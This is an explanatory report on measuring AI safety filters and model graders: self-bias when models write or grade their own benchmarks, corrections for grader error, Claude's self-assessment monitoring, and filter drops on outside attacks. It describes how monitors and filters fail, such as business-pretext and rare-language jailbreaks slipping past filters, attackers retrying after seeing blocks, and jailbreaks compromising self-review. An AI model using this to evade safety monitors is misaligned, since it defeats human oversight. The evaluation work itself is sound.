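| Filter A | 97 | 80 | 88.5 |
| Filter B | 90 | 95 | 92.5 |
| Average | 93.5 | 87.5 | |

Filter A scores 17 points lower on B's tests than on its own, but B's tests are also harder, by 6 points on average. Comparing the two filters on the same tests removes the effect of difficulty. A leads by 7 points on A's tests and B leads by 15 on B's, so a filter's average advantage on its own tests is 11 points. Any difference in quality between the filters cancels out of this average, because it raises one lead and lowers the other by the same amount. Filter B is better by 4 points on average, although anyone who saw only each filter's score on its own tests, 97 for A and 95 for B, would have picked A.

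For a fair comparison, both filters need thresholds that give the same false positive rate. With 1,000 independent tests in each set, the margin of error on the 11 points would be just under 2 points. If near-duplicates reduced each set to the equivalent of 95 independent tests, as in the earlier template example, the margin would be about 6 points.

The comparison can't show how the 11 points divide between the filters, because the same four scores would result if only one set of tests favoured its own filter. A third filter or an independent test set could help settle that. The comparison also can't reveal an attack that both writers left out. If A's and B's tests both omit attacks in Hausa, none of the four scores will reflect how the filters handle them.

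### Models that write their own benchmarks

Two studies from 2025 made comparisons of this kind with models that write benchmarks for general tasks.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured self-bias in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, and all three models translated every text into English. The researchers ranked the three translations of each text, with 1 as the best. They defined self-bias as a model's average rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two models' benchmarks, so a negative number means the model does better on its own. Because the ranks compare translations of the same text, a difficult text doesn't distort them.

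The researchers separated two ways a model could favour itself. In one condition, the model wrote the texts and an unrelated scoring program graded the translations. In a second, the model graded translations of texts that people had written. In a third, the model both wrote the texts and graded the translations.

| Average self-bias, in ranks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
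| Writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Grades the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

When the models did both the writing and the grading, each ranked itself first on average. All three showed more bias than when they only wrote, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the two sources of bias compound. The table clearly supports this only for Claude. The other two models showed no more bias than when they only graded, although this comparison is loose because the texts were different.

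The instructions specified a topic, subtopic, style and length for each text to encourage variety. Even so, each model's texts in Bemba and Aymara were more like its own texts on other topics than like the other models' texts. Some of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrase over and over, and Gemini was better than the other models at turning these into sensible English.

From each set of 200 texts, the researchers picked the 50 that were least like the rest and the 50 that were most alike. When the unrelated program graded, self-bias was smaller on the varied texts for every model. Claude's went from −0.21 to slightly above zero, while GPT-4.1's moved only from −0.30 to −0.20. When the models also graded, filtering for variety made almost no difference for GPT-4.1 and only a modest one for Claude.

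Xu and colleagues also found that texts were easier to translate when the models wrote them together with a reference translation than when they wrote the texts alone. For Gemini in Bemba, the error score fell from 8.5 to 2.7, though for Claude it only fell from 4.1 to 3.9. The researchers attribute this to models avoiding texts that they can't translate well. If one model in a safety pipeline has to write an attack and its correct label in a single step, it may likewise produce mostly attacks that it can label with confidence.

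The bias was much weaker in languages that the models know well. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias stayed within about 0.15 of zero. In a second experiment, with open-ended questions in English and Korean, it was close to zero for Gemini and Claude. But GPT-4.1's was about −0.2 in both languages, roughly the same as in Bemba. Developers write most safety tests in English, so the effect on ordinary harmful requests may be small. It could be larger for jailbreaks that rely on rare languages, ciphers or strange formats.

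*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured self-bias on questions with definite answers. To correct for difficulty, it divided a model's accuracy on a benchmark by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. Self-bias is this relative score on a benchmark the model wrote minus its relative score on one written by people. Across seven models, self-bias averaged 0.103 for maths and 0.058 for general knowledge and reasoning. A model that matched the reference average on the human benchmark would therefore typically score about 10% above the reference average on its own maths questions.

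To find the causes, the researchers changed one factor at a time. To test the effect of style, they had each model rephrase human questions. To test the effect of subject matter, they had another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, rephrase and label each model's own questions. Finally, they kept the human questions but used each model's own labels.

| Share of self-bias | Maths | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
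| Wrong labels | 67% | 80% |
| Subject matter | 18% | 11% |
| Style | 15% | 9% |

Wrong labels matter most because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If it labels a question wrongly and then gives the same wrong answer, the benchmark counts the answer as correct. Yuan and colleagues prove that, averaged over a group of models, labelling one's own questions never lowers the expected score. Suppose one model gives the first of two answers 70% of the time, and another gives the second answer 70% of the time. Whichever answer is correct, each model will agree with its own label 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) but with the other's only 42% of the time. In a filter test, the wrong labels come from the grader.

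Of the three, subject matter is the closest to a gap in coverage. Its effect was small, at 0.025 for maths and 0.008 for the other task, which is evidence against a large effect from omissions in ordinary benchmarks. But both tasks have well-known subject areas, and nobody was searching for questions outside them, whereas attackers do search for inputs that a filter doesn't cover.

Some models had negative scores because they did worse on the model-written benchmarks than on the human one. Yuan and colleagues traced this to contamination, meaning that a model has already seen test questions in training. Contamination raised these models' scores on the human benchmark, which made their self-bias look too low. A separate detection method found signs of contamination in two of the seven models for maths and four for the other task. Filter developers face the same problem when they compare self-written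 tests with public attack collections that may be in the filter's training data.

To reduce self-bias, the *SILENCER* method has models pool their lists of topics, rephrase one another's questions and look at one another's answers before settling on a label. In maths, these steps reduced self-bias only from 0.120 to 0.100. Merging several models' benchmarks into one lowered it to 0.022, and giving some benchmarks more weight than others lowered it to 0.014. The correlation with scores on the human benchmark rose from 0.79 to 0.94.

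Most of the gain came from merging the benchmarks, and much of that is dilution, since a model that wrote a third of the questions can favour itself only on that third. The weighting would need care in a safety test because it gives more weight to benchmarks whose results agree with those of the merged set. If one generator found a real weakness that all the others had missed, its tests could disagree with the rest and so receive less weight.

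### From benchmarks to safety filters

Both studies tested general tasks, so applying their results to safety filters is an inference. It is reasonable because a test writer's habits could affect attacks much as they affect texts or maths questions. One important difference is that, in the benchmark studies, the same model wrote and answered the questions, whereas a filter is usually a smaller model trained on the writer's examples.

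The effect could be weaker or stronger for a filter than in the benchmark studies, where the models learned most of what they knew from material they had not written. A filter has its own earlier training, often on a huge range of ordinary text, so it may recognise attacks that the writer would never have produced. But it learns what counts as harmful largely from the writer's examples. If these leave out a family of attacks, the filter has had no practice with that family, and the tests leave it out too.

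The 11 points in the crossed comparison are therefore only an illustration. The two studies don't show how large the effect is for filters, so a developer would have to measure it.

### Could a model find its own weak points?

The covariance can also be negative. A model told to attack its own weak points might concentrate on the attacks that the filter handles badly. In the earlier example with familiar and unfamiliar attacks, suppose the writer omits only 5% of the unfamiliar kinds but more of the familiar ones, so that its average stays at 10%. Hidden failures then fall from 6.8% of attacks to 0.6%, which is lower than the 1% that independence would give.

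For this to work, the model needs some information about where it fails. Gorbett and colleagues found such information using probes that read models' internal activity. They tried to pick out the false claims among those that two models had both accepted. A score based only on how close the probes were to changing their verdicts ranked a false claim above a true one 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On datasets that the probes had not trained on, the methods tested reached only 64% to 66%. The signal was therefore weaker on unfamiliar material, where a filter most needs help. Because the signal came from internal activity, a model that is simply asked about its weaknesses may not be able to report it.

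Feedback from the filter can make up for poor self-knowledge. The attacking agents in Bolloju's loop can see which attacks get past the filter, so they don't need to predict where it is weak. Casper and colleagues also found that tailoring attacks to the target helps. In a second experiment, they tried to make GPT-3 produce false statements. They paid people to label 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements and trained a classifier on the labels to guide the attack generator. The generator learned to write prompts about US politics, and the responses touched on topics common in misinformation. When they instead used a classifier trained on an existing set of true and false claims, the generator learned to produce nonsense that the classifier labelled as false.

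This only partly supports self-testing, since the attacks came from a different model and people supplied the labels. Feedback can also improve only the attacks that the writer tries. It can turn a weak cipher attack into a strong one, but if the writer never tries ciphers, the filter's response to them stays unknown.

A crossed comparison would show whether a model attacks its own filter more effectively than another model does. If it does, filters should score lower, on average, on their own model's attacks than on a rival's.

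## What if the same model also grades the results?

Every block rate depends on someone deciding which test cases are harmful and which attacks succeeded. A model that makes these decisions will get some wrong, and its errors weaken a safety claim most when they fall on the cases the filter misses.

### How a wrong label hides a failure

Suppose a filter receives 1,000 harmful requests and lets 50 through, for a block rate of 95%. A model then grades the test and wrongly labels 100 of the requests harmless. If its mistakes are unrelated to the filter, about 5 will fall among the 50 misses and 95 among the blocked requests. The test then counts about 45 misses out of 900 requests, so the measured block rate is still about 95%.

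Now suppose that 30 of the 100 mistakes fall among the filter's misses. The test counts those 30 requests as harmless ones that the filter was right to let through, and the other 70 as false positives. That leaves 20 misses out of 900, so the measured block rate rises to 97.8%. The grader has made no more mistakes than before, but the test no longer counts more than half of the filter's misses.

If the grader and the filter interpret the policy the same way, the grader is likely to miss the filter's mistakes. For example, a policy might forbid help with stealing passwords, and the model that wrote the training data might take this to cover only requests for malicious code. The filter may then let through a request for a convincing email in which an IT department asks staff to confirm their login details. If the same model grades the test, it will probably label that request harmless too.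 Wrong labels were the largest source of self-bias in the model-written benchmarks that Yuan and colleagues studied.

Some developers grade the AI model's answers instead of the requests. Any harmful answer the grader misses then lowers the failure count, even if the grader's mistakes are random, because the number of attacks stays the same. Any harmless answer it wrongly marks as harmful raises the count.

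### Correcting for the grader's errors

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model graders. The correction needs the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless answers that it leaves unflagged. The grader's flags include the harmful answers it catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

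observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader reads 10,000 answers that got past a filter and flags 300 of them, or 3%. It wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. If it catches 90% of the harmful ones, the true rate of harmful answers is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 2.2%, but if it catches only 40%, the true rate is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.40 − 0.01), or 5.1%.

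| Sensitivity | Harmful answers caught | Harmful answers missed | False alarms | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 202 | 22 | 98 | 2.2% |
| 40% | 205 | 308 | 95 | 5.1% |

The grader flags 300 answers in both cases, so its output can't show which row is right.

One grader can have both sensitivities at once. For example, a developer might test it on 200 harmful cases, of which the filter blocks 180 and misses 20. If the grader catches 172 of the blocked cases and 8 of the missed ones, its sensitivity is 90% overall but only 40% on the filter's misses. The 10,000 answers all got past the filter, so only the 40% figure applies to them. The developer therefore has to measure sensitivity on cases that the filter let through. These are harder to collect, and 20 are too few to give a precise figure.

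*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much a grader's quality can change from one set of answers to another. It summarises quality as J, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a grader that guesses has a J of 0 and a perfect one has a J of 1. On biology exam questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when it graded answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when it graded answers from Gemma 3 12B. The interval around the lower figure included zero, so the grader may have been no better than guessing on Gemma's answers.

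The correction also divides by J, so when J is low, a small error in it changes the result a lot. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, applying the figures measured on one model to both models gave a confident estimate that the worse model was better. Those grades were for correctness, but a safety grader's J could also differ between answers that a filter blocks and answers that it misses.

Specificity matters most when harmful answers are rare. In the example, specificity is 99%, and about a third of the 300 flags are false alarms. If it were 97%, false alarms could account for all 300 flags, and the corrected rate would be zero. Measuring a specificity of 99% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 harmless answers, far more than most developers label. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a model that judged whether pairs of review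 comments were similar. The researchers estimated a specificity of 96.8% from 94 pairs, so they had to set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%.

The correction fails if the grader flags nothing, because the formula can't turn an observed rate of zero into a true rate above zero, however low the grader's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for AI agents that handle transactions. The grader caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, and in one batch it flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

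### How well do graders agree with people?

Published comparisons between graders and people range from very good to barely better than chance. Much depends on which cases the people check.

In one of the better results, *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports that model graders agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other on a balanced sample of 80 examples. For the choice between safe and unsafe answers, Cohen's kappa was 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But 80 examples give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. If 40 of them were harmful and a grader caught 36, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 77% to 96%.

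Kappa is more useful than plain agreement because harmful answers are often rare. If 5% of answers are harmful, a grader that labels every answer harmless matches people's labels 95% of the time but misses every harmful one.

Researchers sometimes check a grader on deliberately difficult cases. For *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), they labelled responses to prompts on which the grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had given two similar models different verdicts. They agreed with 91% of its verdicts on whether a response was unsafe and 79% of its verdicts on whether a model had wrongly refused a harmless request. This is reassuring for borderline cases, but a prompt could never enter the sample if both models gave a harmful answer and the grader missed both.

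A grader's miss rate should be calculated as a share of harmful responses, and its false alarm rate as a share of harmless ones. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, two safety experts labelled 270 responses. The automated grader matched their labels on 234, missed 26 harmful responses and gave 10 false alarms. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, but both figures are shares of all 270 responses. The published precision implies that about 196 of the responses were harmful, so the grader missed about 13% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 14% of the harmless ones.

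The paper treats its failure rates as lower bounds because the grader missed some harmful responses. This is right for the labelled sample, where most responses were harmful. But if fewer than about half the responses were harmful and the grader's error rates stayed the same, false alarms would outnumber misses and the grader would overstate the failure rate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that graders do much worse on responses to jailbreaks. The researchers attacked four open models with five methods and collected 6,642 human labels. They then tested four established graders on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, the graders were only slightly better than chance.

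That result is better evidence about false alarms than about misses. To save effort, the researchers gave people only the responses that another grader had flagged. The set therefore leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to grade, and any harmful answers that grader missed. The graders were also older open models, so current ones may do better.

False alarms are a particular problem when measuring attacks that make many attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attack with 100 independent attempts will appear to succeed 63% of the time against a system that never gives a harmful answer. One method in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. A developer who relies on such a grader may retrain a filter to stop attacks that never worked.

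Accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models judge explicit harms such as violence more consistently than unsafe financial advice. The study had no correct labels to compare with, and measured only whether graders agreed with themselves and each other. When graders disagree, at least one must be wrong, but they can also agree on a wrong answer.

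Model graders can disagree very often. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three models graded about 280,000 benchmark responses and were unanimous on only about 22% of them, while three coin flips would all match 25% of the time. Two of the graders were small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a panel of stronger models would probably agree more often. The paper's main results use the majority verdict.

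A panel of graders helps if its members make different mistakes. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that panels were less sensitive than single graders to superficial features of an answer, but an apologetic tone swayed even the best panel. This could matter for a safety test, because a model may apologise and then give the harmful answer.

### Combining model labels with human ones

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on every kind of answer it grades. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that doesn't need this assumption. A model labels a large number of answers, and people also label a small random sample. The developer uses the sample to measure how far the model's rate is from the human one, then corrects the rate on the remaining answers:

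estimate = model's rate on the remaining answers + (human rate − model's rate) on the sample

Suppose 21,000 answers got past the filter. People label 1,000 of them at random and find that 51 are harmful. The model flags 30 of the same 1,000, of which 20 are harmful and 10 are not. It therefore puts the harmful rate in the sample at 3%, which is 2.1 percentage points below the 5.1% that people found. The model also flags 3% of the other 20,000 answers, and adding the 2.1 points gives an estimate of 5.1%.

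The width of the interval depends on how often the model and the people disagree. Here the 95% margin of error is about 1.3 points, compared with 1.4 points from the 1,000 human labels alone, so this grader adds very little. A grader with 90% sensitivity would reduce the margin to about 0.8 points. Reaching that margin with human labels alone would take about 2,800 of them.

A poor grader can also make the estimate less precise. If this grader wrongly flagged 3% of harmless answers instead of 1%, the margin would grow to 1.5 points, and the developer would do better to ignore its labels. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the model's contribution according to how informative its labels are. In this example, the margin would fall to about 1.3 points. If the labels were useless, the weight would be close to zero and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the human labels.

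The estimate is unbiased even when the grader is biased (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026). In large samples, it also varies less than the Rogan-Gladen estimate, as Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) states two assumptions behind the method. First, the human-labelled answers and the rest must be independent draws from the same distribution. Second, the model must not have learned from the data used for the estimate. A developer breaks the first assumption by sending people only the answers that the grader flagged. Near-duplicates also break it, as they do for any test. A developer breaks the second by using the human labels to improve the grader's instructions and then reusing those labels for the correction.

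Rare failures remain expensive to measure, because people may find few or no harmful answers in the random sample.

Prediction-powered inference can't repair unrepresentative inputs. A random sample of self-written tests is still self-written, so the interval describes only the generator's distribution.

It can't correct mistaken human labels either, because it treats them as the truth. If the people in the example overlooked one harmful answer in five, the estimate would settle near 4.1% instead of 5.1%, and more labels would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. Such mistakes are plausible, since the two experts who checked responses for *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had a kappa of 0.69, which is far from perfect agreement.

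### A model that reviews its own conversations

Anthropic has deployed a form of self-grading. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude reviews each conversation just after it answers. The system adds a short instruction, and Claude assesses whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. The review takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

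On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier (a general model that follows written instructions for the task) had flagged, at a false positive rate of 1%. Self-assessment flagged 94% of the conversations that the classifier rated as high priority.

These figures measure agreement with another model, so the share of truly harmful conversations that self-assessment catches could be lower or higher. If the classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations, self-assessment catches 78% of those, or 62% of the total, plus an unknown share of the 20% that the classifier missed. Its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. A harmful conversation that only self-assessment catches would count as a false positive, because the classifier labeled it harmless.

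The reviewing model also learned from examples produced by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and can inherit its blind spots, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix. Good agreement between the two models is therefore partly a sign that the training worked. The article also reports that, across four sizes of model, the share of violations caught rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, at the same 1% false positive rate. When the researchers removed all examples of fraud from the training data, the model still caught more than 80% of it. This suggests that the model was applying a general understanding of harm, although the test covered only fraud cases that someone had thought to include.

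The practical results are better evidence that self-assessment adds something. Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and has helped improve Anthropic's other classifiers. 凤凰网 reports that in one case it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and that Anthropic sent evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Since self-assessment found misuse that the other methods missed, it must have at least some different blind spots, even though it relies on the model that took part in the conversation.

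There is good reason to doubt that self-review is enough on its own. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a separate classifier is isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate, while self-review uses the same model in the same conversation. A jailbreak could therefore compromise both the answer and the review.

But a model may answer a request even if it can recognise it as harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the questions that it correctly identified as harmful when asked to judge them. For Mistral Large, the figure was above 50%. Asking a model separately whether a request is harmful can therefore catch some of the harmful requests that it would answer.

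The review works less well when attackers can see its verdicts. According to the Phoenix article, when the review blocked attacks in real time, attackers could see what triggered a block and try again, so their success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. Anthropic instead runs the review in the background and groups the flags by organisation, so that staff can investigate accounts with repeated serious flags.

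Newly discovered misuse also can't show how much misuse every method still misses. Anthropic faced this problem when it reviewed contractors' conversations that had run without its biological-weapons filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 checked every message from a person and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

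People can find false alarms by reading flagged transcripts, but to measure misses they need to read a random sample of the unflagged ones. Even if they read 3,000 of those and found nothing harmful, by the rule of three up to 0.1% could still be harmful, or about 133,000 of the 133 million chats.

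## How do filters score on attacks from another source?

A developer can check a filter's score on self-written tests by running the filter on attacks that someone else wrote. In published comparisons the score usually falls, by anywhere from a point or two to more than fifty points. The change of author may not explain the whole drop, because the new attacks may also be harder, cover other subjects, follow another policy or come with a different share of harmless requests, and any of these can lower a score.

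### Ten filters and 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available filters on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 that Young created for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

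Accuracy counts both the harmful prompts that a filter blocks and the harmless ones that it lets through. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that blocks almost nothing would therefore score far lower on the new set, even if it missed the same share of attacks in both. Young's totals can be used to estimate block rates on the harmful prompts alone, assuming that each filter handled the ten harmless new prompts as well as it did harmless prompts overall.

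| Filter | Published drop in accuracy (points) | Estimated block rate, public | Estimated block rate, new | Drop in block rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 85% | 38% | 47 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 49% | 23% | 26 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 22% | 19% | 3 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 50% | 48% | 2 |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's drop nearly disappears when only harmful prompts are counted, because it missed about four in five of them in both sets. Most of its accuracy on the public prompts came from letting harmless ones through. Qwen3Guard's drop is real, since its block rate fell by at least 53 points regardless of how it handled the ten harmless prompts. Granite-Guardian's score fell the least, but it had less room to fall because it blocked only about half of the harmful prompts in both sets. In 11% of its responses, it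 also started answering the prompt like a chatbot instead of giving a verdict.

Young suspects that the filters' training data included some of the public prompts, many of which were jailbreaks that had circulated since 2022 or 2023. But the new prompts also differed in kind. A typical public prompt asks for a script that hijacks someone's computer to mine cryptocurrency without detection. In one new prompt, a person claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get into the vendor database. More than half of the new prompts used a business or research pretext, and no filter caught more than a quarter of those with a business pretext.

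The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely (kappa 0.89). But a filter that sees only the message can't tell an impostor from a real supplier, so some of these misses may be reasonable decisions. Young also acknowledges a possible bias towards attack styles that seemed likely to succeed, and says the drop does not prove contamination.

Testing Qwen3Guard on new prompts of the old kind, such as plain requests for malware, would help separate the two explanations. If it still blocked about 90% of them, the pretexts would explain most of its drop. If it blocked far fewer, contamination would be the better explanation.

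The study shows how much a filter's score can depend on familiar tests, which may or may not be self-written. It doesn't measure self-bias, because outsiders wrote the new prompts, and most of the public ones came from collections that the filters' developers had no part in.

### When benchmarks measure different things

In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) used one model, a version of Mixtral 8x7B, to write both the training and evaluation queries for a filter built at Apple. They published scores only on four public benchmarks, so nobody else can calculate how much the filter's scores fell on data from another source.

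They report F1, which combines the block rate and precision into one number between 0 and 1 (their harmonic mean).

| Benchmark | Filter's F1 | Best earlier F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.615 | 0.814 |
| ToxicChat | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| WildGuard | 0.848 | 0.758 |
| HarmBench | 0.874 | 0.861 |

The filter's training data included the training portions of ToxicChat and WildGuard, so those two benchmarks were not fully external. The filter did well on one of them and poorly on the other. It fell furthest behind on the OpenAI set, which Ilin and colleagues suspect contains kinds of harm that their training data did not cover.

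F1 scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare because F1 depends on how common harmful requests are. In ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot, only about 7% of the test prompts are toxic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Its F1 is 0.92 if half of the requests are harmful but only 0.70 if 7% are. HarmBench has no harmless requests, so a filter can't raise a false alarm there, and an F1 of 0.874 means that it blocked about 78% of the requests.

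Outside tests can also look much easier than internal ones when they are scored with different metrics. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two open models that read a written policy and apply it to a text. The larger model had an accuracy of 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test, but an F1 of 82.9% on a moderation set from 2022 and 79.3% on ToxicChat.

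On the internal test, a model gets credit for a text only if it classifies the text correctly under several policies at once. A model with 90% accuracy on each of seven unrelated policies would get all seven right for only 48% of texts. OpenAI had released the 2022 set, so that wasn't an outsider's work either.

Comparing two models on the same tests is more informative. The larger safeguard model beat gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose OpenAI model, by 3.1 points on both OpenAI's internal test and its 2022 set. On ToxicChat, the only set from another organisation, it trailed by 1.7 points. An advantage on OpenAI's own tests would produce this pattern, but so could the change of instructions, since OpenAI used its internal policies with the 2022 set and a short hand-written prompt with ToxicChat. OpenAI's report also doesn't say whether a model wrote any of the internal test, so even a real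 advantage might not come from self-written data.

A change of subject or policy can cause a large drop in a filter's score even when the same author wrote both tests. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, ran 19 filters on tests that language models wrote based on more than 150 policy documents. Meta's LlamaGuard 4 had an F1 of 0.84 on the cybersecurity tests and 0.05 on the tests based on the EU AI Act. A developer who compared a filter's scores on a self-written cybersecurity test and someone else's AI Act test could easily mistake such a gap for self-bias.

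### Detectors fitted on synthetic attacks

Some studies avoid the problem with F1 by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly picked attack a more suspicious score than a randomly picked harmless input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common attacks are, so it shows how well a detector can separate attacks from harmless inputs, but not how many attacks it will block at the threshold a developer picks.

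Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested Attention Tracker, which detects prompt injections, or hostile instructions placed in text that a model reads. The detector measures how a language model divides its attention between the user's instruction and the other text, on the theory that an attack draws attention away from the instruction. It relies on a few of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which words influence each other. The detector's developers chose these heads using examples written by GPT-4.

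The detector's AUROC, averaged over five language models, was 0.97 on deepset, a public collection that *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes as direct injections in standalone prompts. The average was 0.57, little better than guessing, on AgentDojo, where the attacks are hidden in material that an agent retrieves while handling tasks such as banking.

Both sets came from outsiders, so the 0.40 difference is not between a detector's own tests and other people's. The heads chosen with GPT-4's examples worked almost perfectly on one outside set. When Kawasaki and Lee chose the heads with examples from AgentDojo, the average on AgentDojo rose only to 0.62, so the synthetic data was not the main cause of the failure.

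Their analysis points to the detector's design. In one of the five models, about 42% of the heads attended more to the user's instruction during an AgentDojo attack, but Attention Tracker uses only heads that attend less. Kawasaki and Lee built a variant that can use both kinds. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.62 when it was trained on the GPT-4 data and 0.94 when it was trained on AgentDojo data. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 51 AgentDojo examples for both training and testing, and the 95% interval around the 0.94 runs from 0.84 to 1.

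*An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026) reports a much smaller drop. Its filter screens text, such as roadside advisories, before a language model acts on it. The filter's AUROC was 0.94 on the paper's own test set and 0.91 and 0.89 on two outside sets. Dewangan and Msahli take this as evidence that the filter did not overfit to synthetic data.

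The outside sets are weaker evidence than they seem. For the first, the researchers converted recorded network attacks on databases and operating systems into text. Nobody wrote these attacks to fool a language model, and they may look so unlike a traffic message that they are easy to spot. For the second, the researchers altered 500 real roadside advisories with the same methods that had produced their own attacks, so only the advisories were independent. The filter's score still fell more on this set than on the first, so a change in who wrote the attacks can't explain the larger drop.

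The published figures for the second outside set also conflict. The filter missed 4.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.1% of harmless texts, so a random attack would score above the threshold and a random harmless text below it 92.8% of the time (0.958 × 0.969). The AUROC is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text, so it must be at least 0.928, but the paper reports 0.89. Either the error rates or the AUROC must be wrong, unless they describe different parts of the system.

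*UniGuard* (2026) gives better evidence that training on synthetic data can carry over to other tests. The paper reports that a filter with 600 million parameters, trained entirely on synthetic data, was competitive with much larger models, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, on benchmarks with formats or policies absent from its training data. It does not claim that the filter would hold up against entirely new kinds of harm.

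### Same test, different training data

If the test stays the same and only the training data changes, a harder test can't explain a drop in score. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) came close to this design, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 examples of attacks and harmless text. The filters were simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. When training and test examples came from the same datasets, the AUROC was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the classifier on it. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

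For six datasets with official test sets, Fomin also compared accuracy on each dataset with and without training examples from the same source.

| Dataset | Source included in training | Source left out | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
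| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns use different examples from each dataset, but the examples should be similarly difficult. The enron dataset contains only harmless emails, so its drop comes entirely from false positives, which rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. A developer who checks only the block rate on outside attacks would miss this kind of failure.

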